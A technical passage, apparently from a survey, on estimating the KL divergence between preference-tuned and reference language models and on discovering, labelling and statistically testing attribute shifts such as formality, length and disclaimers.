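k2 is a square, so it can't be negative, but it is biased. Its expected value is half the variance of the log ratio plus half the square of the divergence, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). When two models are close, that is nearly the same as the divergence. Schulman tested it on pairs of normal distributions and found a bias of 0.2% at a divergence of 0.005 nats and 25% at 0.5 nats. In the formality example, k2 averages 0.121 instead of 0.105.

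k3 is k1 with ρ − 1 added. Over the tuned model's responses ρ averages exactly 1, provided that the tuned model gives some probability to everything the reference model can write, so the addition doesn't change the expected value. It does cancel much of the noise, because ρ − 1 is low when k1 is high. k3 can't be negative either, since log ρ never exceeds ρ − 1. In Schulman's test at 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the divergence for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. In the formality example it drops from 0.48 to 0.07, and about 48 responses give the precision that took 2,100 with k1.

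This advantage can reverse when the models are far apart. If the tuned model responded formally 99.9% of the time, the true divergence would be 1.60 nats. Nearly every response would be formal, with a k1 of 1.61 and a k3 of 0.81. k3 is still unbiased, because the one informal response in a thousand has a k3 of 792. But a sample of 100 responses will probably include no informal ones, and k3 will then give about half the true divergence.

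Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that removes part of the noise at its source. It uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known. After each sampled prefix, both models supply a full distribution over the next token, and the KL divergence between those two distributions is a finite sum over the vocabulary. The estimator computes it at every position of the sampled response and adds up the results:

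$$\hat D_{\mathrm{RB}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\big).$$

This estimate is unbiased because sequence-level KL equals the expected sum of next-token divergences. It can't be negative, since every term is a KL divergence, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. The only remaining randomness comes from which prefixes are sampled. If the first token determined whether a response would be formal, and the models agreed on everything else, every sampled response would give exactly 0.105. The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the models, but it requires the full next-token distributions, which aren't available through an interface that returns only the top few probabilities.

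To test the estimators, the researchers used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews as the reference and trained it further with DPO to write positive reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The measurements here are for one response per prompt, with the variance in nats squared.

| Estimator | Bias | Can be negative? | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
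| Monte Carlo (k1) | None | Yes | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| k2 | Grows with the divergence | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| k3 | None in theory | No | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.45 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | None | No | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The standard deviations appear to be for the average over all 512 prompts. If so, a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats under k1, and estimates from 20 prompts should be much noisier than those in the table. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator has about half the variance of k1, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision.

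k3 did badly. Its mean was almost half a nat too low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability in computing ρ. Undersampling, as in the 99.9% example, would have the same effect. The gap between the two means implies that ρ averaged 0.52 in their samples instead of 1, as it would if the samples contained too few of the negative reviews that the reference model finds far more likely. Weighting the added term optimally brought the standard deviation back to 0.16, no better than k1. As for k2, half the square of 6.76 is already 22.8, so its expected value here would be more than three times the true divergence.

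These problems apply to k2 and k3 when ρ is a ratio of whole-response probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that whole-response k3 also became unstable during training of diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. For ordinary language models, it is more common to compute the estimator at each token and sum the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. A single token's ratio is usually much less extreme than a whole response's. The 2.54 is a good reason to avoid whole-response k3, but it isn't evidence against the token-by-token version.

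Someone who takes a KL figure from a training log needs to know which estimator produced it. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3. The figure also doesn't show that the KL penalty was effective. Shah and colleagues show that k1, when added directly to the training loss, estimates the divergence correctly but has an average gradient of zero, so it doesn't keep the model near the reference.

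### Sampling source and direction

The responses have to be sampled from the distribution that comes first in the KL divergence. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 still gives a nonnegative number for tokens from any other source, but that number doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. This problem arises when both models score human-written responses, or when responses are sampled at a temperature of 0.7 but their probabilities are computed at a temperature of 1. The temperature mismatch can be fixed by computing both models' probabilities at the sampling temperature and reporting the result as the divergence at that temperature.

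Sampling from the reference model and swapping the two models in the formula estimates the KL divergence in the other direction, which is more sensitive to kinds of response that tuning has nearly eliminated. If jokes make up 5% of the reference model's responses and 0.01% of the tuned model's, the divergence computed only on whether a response is a joke is 0.05 nats for tuned against reference and 0.26 nats for reference against tuned. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during reinforcement learning and found that a larger β sharply reduced the tuned-against-reference divergence, which is the one used in the penalty, while the other fell much more slowly. A low KL figure from training is therefore weak evidence that the model still produces every kind of response the reference model did.

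### Per response or per token

Sequence-level KL is a sum over positions, so it tends to be larger for longer responses. If two models differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 2 nats for 100-token responses and 10 nats for 500-token ones. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the penalty grows at least in proportion to length when a model deviates steadily on a fixed fraction of positions. Preference tuning often makes responses longer, so the divergence per response can increase during training even if the difference at each token stays the same.

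Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but then later tokens dilute any change that depends on one early token. The 0.105 nats for formality comes to 0.001 nats per token in a 100-token response and 0.0002 in a 500-token one, although the shift in formality is the same.

The average also depends on whether we pool all the tokens or average within each response first and then across responses. If two responses have 2 nats each, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 900, pooling gives 4/1,000, or 0.004 nats per token, while averaging within each response first gives 0.011. The formula in *KDRL* (2025) pools the tokens, which gives long responses more weight.

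The divergence per response is better to compare with an attribute shift, because attributes belong to whole responses and the inequality derived later in this section holds only for the per-response total. A report should also give the mean response length for both models. It should state the length limit too, because if responses are cut off at 256 tokens, the measured divergence covers only those first 256 tokens and can't exceed that of the full responses.

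### Where in a response the models differ

The next-token divergences also show how much each position contributes to the total. The most detailed study of this kind, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning. It compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with two versions trained to solve maths problems. Each trained model answered problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the researchers then computed the next-token distributions of that model and the base model at every position of those answers.

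They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,A),\qquad A=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2 (0.693 nats), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. That mattered because the team discarded each model's least likely tokens, as the models' sampling settings did, and KL divergence can be infinite after such a cut. Unlike next-token KL divergences, however, Jensen–Shannon values don't add up to a sequence-level divergence.

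In the version trained with DAPO, which the team ran without a KL penalty, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero. In the other version, trained under tighter constraints, over 98% did. The divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose a little again near the end. The few positions that did diverge had a large effect on accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similar number of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers removed it.

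SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, throughout the response. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce sparse changes, and preference tuning may or may not do so. A checker that scores only the final answer does little to reward changes in phrasing, whereas people who compare two responses often react to phrasing.

Evidence about chat models is older and covers SFT and preference tuning together. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) counts a position as shifted if the chat model's most likely token ranks below third in the base model's distribution. *Nudging* (2024) applied the same cut-off to chat versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. The base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at more than 80% of the shifted positions but at only 11% of all positions, so fewer than 14% of positions can have been shifted.

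Two models can agree at most positions and still write different responses. All of these studies compare the models on text that the tuned model has already begun. Once a response opens with "Dear Sir or Madam", the base model will also continue formally, and the two distributions will agree for the rest of the letter, even if the base model would rarely have opened that way itself.

### What the training objective predicts for an attribute

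Sequence-level KL is also the link between the reward and attribute shares, through the exact solution to the RLHF objective. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the solution's exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

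Solved for the reward, as in DPO, this gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting that into the objective, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does in its proof, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

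Suppose every formal response to a prompt has a reward 0.1 higher than every informal one. The normalising constant *Z* cancels from the odds of a formal response, so tuning multiplies those odds by exp(0.1/β). If formal responses start with a 20% share, their odds are 0.25. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is *e*, or 2.72, which raises the odds to 0.68 and the share to about 40%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is 7.39 and the share rises to about 65%.

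Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and show that such values strongly magnify a majority preference. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability, the optimal policy at a β of 0.1 produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

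Rewards usually vary within a category, and the average reward of each category is then not enough to predict the shift. The odds change by the ratio of the two categories' averages of exp(*r*/β), taken over the reference model's responses:

$$\frac{P^*(a)}{P^*(b)}=\frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid a]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid b]}.$$

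The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-reward responses in each category. If every formal response has a reward of 0.1, while 90% of informal responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have 0.5, formal responses have twice the average reward (0.1 against 0.05). But at a β of 0.1, the optimal policy lowers the formal share from 20% to 4%, because it concentrates on the informal responses with a reward of 0.5.

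This is also a counterexample to a theorem in an informal note by Huang, *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*. The theorem splits the reference model's responses into an aligned and an unaligned part, and states that probability always moves to the aligned part if its responses correlate positively with reward. With ten equally likely responses of each kind, the formality case meets the theorem's conditions, but probability moves to the unaligned part. The proof assumes that a positive correlation with *r* implies a positive correlation with exp(*r*/β), which isn't true in general. Huang is right, however, that with finite rewards the optimal policy never gives zero probability to a response that the reference model could write.

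The prediction also applies to each prompt separately. If the 20% is an average because half the prompts have a formal share of 40% and the rest have none, the same multiplier of 2.72 raises the average to 32%, not 40%, since odds of zero stay at zero.

Training may not reach the optimum. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, PPO left support for immigration unchanged even though every comparison favoured it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way training can fall short of the optimum. A language model can easily learn to repeat one good response but may be unable to spread probability over all good responses in the right proportions, so a small β can push it towards repetition. The formula is most useful for showing what the objective rewards.

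### Splitting the total between an attribute and everything else

Suppose a labeller puts each response in exactly one category *a*. The probability of a response is then the probability of its category times its probability within that category. The log ratio splits into two parts, and averaging them over the tuned model's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_aP(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,a)\big).$$

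Here *P* and *P*_ref are the two models' attribute distributions on the prompt. The first term on the right is the divergence between these distributions. The remainder measures how far the responses within each category changed. It can't be negative, so the attribute's divergence on a prompt never exceeds the total. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which processing the responses can't increase the divergence between the two models. The inequality also covers a labeller that makes random errors, provided its labels depend only on the response and not on which model wrote it.

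The film-review experiment shows how large the remainder can be. Its DPO training targeted a single attribute, positive sentiment. If half of the reference model's reviews were positive and all of the tuned model's were, the sentiment labels would account for log 2, or about 0.69, of the 6.76 nats. The other 90% would be change within the positive reviews. The labels could account for the whole total on a prompt with that divergence only if fewer than about one in 860 of the reference model's reviews were positive. Part of the explanation may be that the classifier ranked responses by how certainly positive they were, so training also favoured emphatic reviews over mildly positive ones.

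Changes in wording can produce a large total without changing any attribute of interest. Suppose a response contains 50 places where either of two synonyms would do, and the reference model picks each half the time, while the tuned model picks one of them 90% of the time. Each place adds 0.37 nats, for a total of 18.4. If tuning instead raises the share of formal responses from 20% to 100% and changes nothing else, the total is 1.61 nats. A model with a total of 18 nats may therefore have changed less in tone than one with a total of 2.

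A small total is more informative than a large one because it limits the shift in every attribute at once, including attributes nobody thought to label. If the sequence-level KL on a prompt is 0.02 nats and the reference model's formal share is 20%, the tuned model's share must lie between about 12% and 28%. Because the KL estimate has sampling error, it is safer to calculate this range from the upper end of its confidence interval. Above 1.61 nats, the total in this example no longer rules out any increase in the formal share, even to 100%.

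The limit still holds after averaging over prompts, but opposite changes can cancel out. If the formal share rises from 20% to 40% on half the prompts and falls from 40% to 20% on the others, the average share stays at 30%, and the divergence between the averaged distributions is zero. The total divergence on each kind of prompt would still be at least 0.09 nats.

It is also wrong to divide the total among attributes by adding up their separate divergences. If formal responses are always long and informal ones always short in both models, formality and length each have a divergence of 0.105 nats, but their joint divergence is also 0.105, not the sum of 0.21. To split the total properly, you would measure formality first and then length within each level of formality. When attributes overlap, the amount credited to each depends on which is measured first.

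## Choosing which attributes to measure

The sequence-level KL measures how much the tuned model differs from its base model, but not which attributes changed. To learn whether tuning made the model's responses more formal, more cautious or just longer, researchers have to choose which attributes to measure, and the results won't show changes in any others. They can count features of the text directly, write a list of categories in advance, or derive the list from data.

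### Counts, fixed lists and discovery

A short program can count words, headings, bullet points and tables, or compute word-prevalence scores like those of Ming and colleagues. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used such counts to check what other methods had found about two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. LaTeX equations appeared in 5.2% of the stable release's responses and 11.1% of the preview's. Counts need no labeller, and anyone who repeats them on the same responses gets the same numbers. They are much less useful for measuring tone or stance. The number of exclamation marks, for example, is a poor measure of enthusiasm.

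These attributes can come from a fixed list, such as Bhatia and colleagues' three stances or Kim and colleagues' preference features, which are grouped into five domains. Different studies can use the same list, and because its author wrote it before seeing any results, nobody can have picked the categories to fit them. But the list contains only what its author thought of. Kempf and colleagues examined a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and found that its responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. A list about financial risk and harm would have missed this difference in length.

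Discovery can find changes that nobody expected, but it can also produce attributes that are vague, redundant or false.

### Discovering attributes in preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive attributes from preference datasets without starting from a list. They first identify how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, and only then look at which one people chose.

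The researchers first compute an embedding of each response in a pair, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. The individual numbers in this difference have no readable meaning, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each difference as a combination of 32 features and then reconstructs the difference from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error while allowing only about four features per pair to be nonzero. Under this limit, a feature tends to represent one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis, and its sign shows which response has more of it. Each dataset has its own autoencoder.

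To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. The researchers repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, GPT-5-mini judges which response fits it better in 300 other pairs, and the researchers correlate these judgements with the feature's values. They keep the description with the highest correlation if that correlation is statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features have a description that meets this test. The mean correlation is only 0.33, so a name captures only part of what its feature represents. Someone who later uses the name as an attribute is measuring what the words describe, which may differ from the original feature.

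Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to people's choices:

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(a+b_jz_j+c\,\ell).$$

Here *z_j* is the value of feature *j*, positive if response *A* has more of it, and ℓ is the difference in word count. With length held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of preferring *A* by exp(*b_j*). (The paper mistakenly says it multiplies the log-odds.) The researchers also convert each coefficient into a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that a response is chosen when it has more of the feature minus the chance when it has less.

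They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tülu 3 preference mixture and a set of Reddit comments. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
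| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The same attribute can have opposite effects in different datasets. LMArena's users favour an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators dislike it, so a developer who mixes the two can't easily predict whether tuning will make the model more or less formal. Tuning might also cause unintended shifts. Movva and colleagues think the annotators disliked mentions of sustainability because they were irrelevant to the questions, but a model could learn to avoid the subject even where it matters.

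The researchers tested how much of people's preferences the features explain by using the features to predict people's choices. They report AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly drawn pair in which *A* won above one in which *B* won. Guessing gives 0.5. Over the five datasets they study most closely, the features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. Most of what drives the choices on HH-RLHF is therefore something other than the named features.

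The features also matched people's stated reasons. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method that asks a language model to propose principles behind the choices, produced 28 statistically significant features out of 50 candidates, compared with 43 for the autoencoder, though its features were usually broader.

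### Preference data only predict a shift

These numbers all describe which responses people chose in a dataset, not how a tuned model behaves. Tuning may weaken, amplify or redirect those preferences.

Movva and colleagues did measure how one feature affects the training of a reward model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of a feature for refusing harmful requests, then trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Reversing the labels raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. This is good evidence that the feature affects what a reward model learns, but it doesn't show how often a language model tuned with that reward model would refuse.

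Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, study the reward model directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and fitted

$$r(x,y)=a_x+\sum_j b_j f_j(y)+\varepsilon,$$

where *f_j*(*y*) is 1 if the response has feature *j* and 0 otherwise, and *a_x* absorbs differences between prompts. The coefficient *b_j* is the feature imprint: the extra reward for a response with the feature, holding the other features constant. The researchers compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained before HH-RLHF was added to its data and one after. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

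Putting an imprint into the exact solution to the RLHF objective doesn't give a useful forecast, because average rewards don't determine that solution and training may stop far from it. If harmless responses earned exactly 2.09 more than harmful ones and nothing else varied, tuning to the exact solution would multiply the odds of a harmless response by about 8 with β at 1, and by more than a billion with β at 0.1. The starting share also limits the shift. If 99% of the SFT model's responses are already harmless, harmlessness can rise by at most one percentage point, whatever its imprint. Even the direction of an imprint can differ from what the annotators wanted, since the later reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of pairs.

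*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features from inside a reward model instead of using labelled ones, then sorts them by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. These features still describe the reward model, not the model trained with it.

Direct forecasts of behaviour can also be far off. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts unintended behaviour from the training data before tuning. On one task with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted the right direction of change, but the predicted rate was 23.20% and the rate after tuning was 63.40%. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit for annotating the same traits in preference datasets and in models' responses, so researchers can check whether a trait that people rewarded became more common.

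### Finding differences between two models' responses

To measure a shift, it makes more sense to look for attributes in the two models' responses. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to read two models' responses to the same prompts and propose axes along which they differ, such as from formal to friendly. Two smaller language models then judge which response ranks higher on each axis. They see every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The researchers discard axes on which the judges agree too little or the two compared models hardly differ. GPT-4o then looks for new axes in the response pairs that the remaining axes don't distinguish.

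The separability score for an axis is an average over prompts, where each prompt counts as +1 if the first model's response ranks higher, −1 if the second's does and 0 for a tie. For a yes-or-no attribute, this equals the attribute shift. In the running example, only the tuned model's response is formal on 32% of prompts and only the reference model's on 12%, so both the score and the shift are 0.20. But if the judges compare degrees of formality, a tuned model that is slightly more formal on every prompt scores 1.00, even if no response crosses the boundary between informal and formal. The score is therefore useful for finding attributes but can't replace the shift.

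In a comparison of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the axes VibeCheck discovered could be used to identify which model wrote which response 80.34% of the time, against 72.10% for ten axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. The discovered axes were no better than the listed ones for predicting users' preferences. VibeCheck also found eight of the ten observations that 200 annotators had already made when comparing ChatGPT's answers with human ones. One of the two it missed was that ChatGPT makes up facts, which is hard to notice without checking the answers. Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeated runs can produce different axes.

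In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace the language model that proposes differences with a sparse autoencoder containing about 61,000 labelled features. They pass both models' responses through a third model, record which features appear in each response, and rank the features by the difference in frequency. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other frontier models, by 20 percentage points. Their method found larger differences than language-model baselines did, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost.

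Kempf and colleagues compared both approaches on real user prompts and found them about equally good once they had improved the language-model version. They question using frequency differences to rank methods, because the difference combines how often a behaviour appears in only one of the two responses with how reliably it then identifies which model wrote that response. In the running example, exactly one response is formal on 44% of prompts, and 73% of those formal responses are the tuned model's, which gives a difference of about 20 points. A behaviour that appears in 20% of the tuned model's responses and none of the other model's has the same difference.

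A rare difference can also be the important one. Harmful advice distinguished the model trained on risky financial advice on only 3.4% of the test prompts, but on those prompts it always identified the right model. Discovery can only find attributes that the chosen prompts elicit. In another test, both approaches missed that a fine-tuned model had learned to assume its user was female, because hardly any of the prompts brought the assumption out.

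Most of these comparisons involve models from different developers or models fine-tuned for purposes other than general preference tuning. To study preference tuning, you would run the same procedures on the SFT model and the preference-tuned model.

### Where the category boundaries fall

How you divide an attribute into categories can determine the result. Suppose the reference model's responses are 30% casual, 20% formal and 50% neutral in tone, and the tuned model's are 10%, 40% and 50%. The table shows how merging categories affects the KL divergence of the tuned model's distribution from the reference model's.

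| Categories | Reference | Tuned | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, formal, neutral | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Casual or formal, neutral | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Formal, everything else | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.105 |
| Casual, everything else | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.116 |

Someone who measures only whether responses have a neutral tone will find no shift, although a fifth of the probability has moved from casual to formal. The third row, the running example, doesn't show that the new formal responses replaced casual ones.

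Splitting a category never lowers the true divergence, but very fine categories contain fewer responses, so their shares are noisier, and a labeller may struggle to tell neighbouring categories apart. In the Gemini comparison, the language-model approach detected that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder approach detected more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a Markdown table. Both findings are correct, but the first is much easier to act on. Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct features in Community Alignment with a 32-feature autoencoder and 72 with a 128-feature one. Across all seven datasets, the larger autoencoder did not improve predictions of people's choices.

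It is usually best to label responses with fine-grained categories and merge them later, since splitting a merged category requires labelling again. Deciding on the merges before seeing the results makes it harder to pick the version with the most interesting shift. For a numerical attribute such as length, it is better to keep the original values, because a boundary at 300 words, for example, would hide an increase from 200 to 290.

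Categories can also be exclusive or overlapping. With exclusive categories, each response belongs to exactly one, so the shares sum to one and a divergence over them makes sense. They work well for stance, provided there is a category for mixed responses. Most discovered attributes overlap, because the same response can be formal, contain a list and end with a disclaimer. If these attributes have shares of 40%, 60% and 30%, the total is 130%, so the shares don't form a distribution and a KL divergence computed from them is meaningless. It is better to treat each as a separate yes-or-no attribute with its own shift. The alternative is to make every combination a category, which is manageable for three attributes (eight combinations) but not for ten (1,024).

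Overlap also complicates regressions. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation, because the regression can't reliably separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together. A remaining feature's imprint may then include the effect of a dropped one.

### Length as a confounder

Longer responses have more room for examples, disclaimers or headings, so an increase in any of these after tuning may be a side effect of length. Movva and colleagues include length in their regression to control for it, and report that features resembling length appear among the preferences otherwise. That control assumes a particular relationship between length and preference. When comparing two models, you can instead compare responses of similar length (stratification).

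Suppose the two models include disclaimers at these rates.

| Length of response | Reference: share of responses | Reference: with disclaimer | Tuned: share of responses | Tuned: with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Long | 20% | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 100% | 36% |

The total shift is +20 points, but within each length group it is +5. Applying the reference model's mix of lengths to the tuned model's disclaimer rates gives an adjusted rate of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45% = 21%, which is 5 points above the reference. The other 15 points come from the tuned model writing more long responses.

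You would use perhaps five length groups, with boundaries set from both models' pooled responses. If a group contains very few responses from one model, that model's rate in the group is unreliable, and weighting can't fix it. Stratifying would hardly work for the Qwen models that averaged 68 and 496 tokens, because few of their responses would have similar lengths.

A report should give both the total and the length-adjusted figure and explain what each measures. The total measures the change users see, which is 20 points more disclaimers in responses at their actual length. Adjusting for length can remove part of the change you wanted to measure, because adding a disclaimer also makes a response longer.

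### Discovering on one half and testing on the other

Searching through many attributes will turn up differences even when the two models are identical. Suppose you compare 1,000 unrelated attributes, each with a true share of 20% in both models, using 1,000 responses per model. The largest apparent increase will typically be about 6 points, which is over three standard errors. On fresh responses, the change in that same attribute would average zero. Real shifts also tend to look larger than they are in the data used to find them.

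The remedy is to split the prompts at random, search one half for attributes, write them down with their categories, and then measure them on the other half. The split has to be by prompt, because two responses to the same prompt are often so similar that having one in each half would leak information. Halving the responses per model from 1,000 to 500 raises the standard error of the 20-point formality shift from 2 to 2.8 points, which is still small compared with the shift. Attributes from a list written in advance can be measured on all the prompts.

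In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for behaviour patterns in a target model. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false on average, depending on the method. Using half the queries for discovery and half for a formal test lowered this to around their 10% target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Although they studied one model at a time, searching for differences between two models carries the same risk of false discoveries.

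*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the split to pairs of models. One language model proposes a difference from about 20 pairs of responses. Another receives the proposal and a response to a new prompt, but not the name of the model that wrote it, and scores how well the response fits the description of each model. The researchers test whether the scores separate the two models and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings to a chosen level *q*. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *kq*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* findings. With 32 attributes and *q* at 5%, a finding that passes alone needs a p-value below 0.0016, while ten can pass together if the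 tenth-smallest p-value is below 0.0156.

As a test, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and the procedure recovered the persona in every run. They then compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts that ask for completions about people and other entities, about 10 of 50 passed. The altered model was vaguer and less accurate on these prompts. Finding no difference on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that there is none on another.

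A difference that passes the test may still be a poor attribute. Descriptions pass if they help tell the models apart, so many combine several traits. One described a model as adding narrative asides, making contradictory claims and sometimes endorsing problematic statements. Each of these traits needs its own definition, and its own test on prompts that weren't used to find it, before anyone can report a shift.

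## Labelling responses with a language model and correcting its errors

When there are thousands of responses, researchers usually use another language model to label each one according to the attribute's written definition. The labels will contain errors, and the error rates may differ between the base model's responses and the tuned model's. The measured shift therefore combines the real change in the responses with any change in the labeller's error rates. A few hundred human labels are often enough to estimate these error rates and correct for them.

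### Writing the labelling prompt

The prompt should define each category clearly enough to settle borderline cases. For example, it might define a formal response as one that uses full sentences, avoids slang and contractions, and addresses the reader as a business letter would. It should also specify how to label responses that change tone halfway through, and that length, layout and accuracy should not affect the label. Borderline examples are more useful in the prompt than obvious ones.

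The wording of the prompt can affect accuracy a lot. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eight prompts that told Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to sort users' messages into categories. On 20 hand-labelled messages, accuracy ranged from 35% for a prompt with negative phrasing to 65% for prompts that included examples. A larger labeller may be less sensitive to wording. Twenty messages are too few to choose a prompt, because the 95% intervals for the best and worst prompts overlap. In repeated draws of 20 messages, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best one 43% of the time.

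Messages or responses used to improve the labelling prompt can't also be used to validate it. Arawjo applies this rule even to informal adjustments, such as rewording an instruction after reading a few disagreements, because they make the labeller look more accurate on those items than it will be on others.

The labeller shouldn't be told which model wrote a response. This means removing model names and phrases in which a model identifies itself, and shuffling both models' responses into one batch. The same version of the labeller should label every response. Differences in style can still affect the labels.

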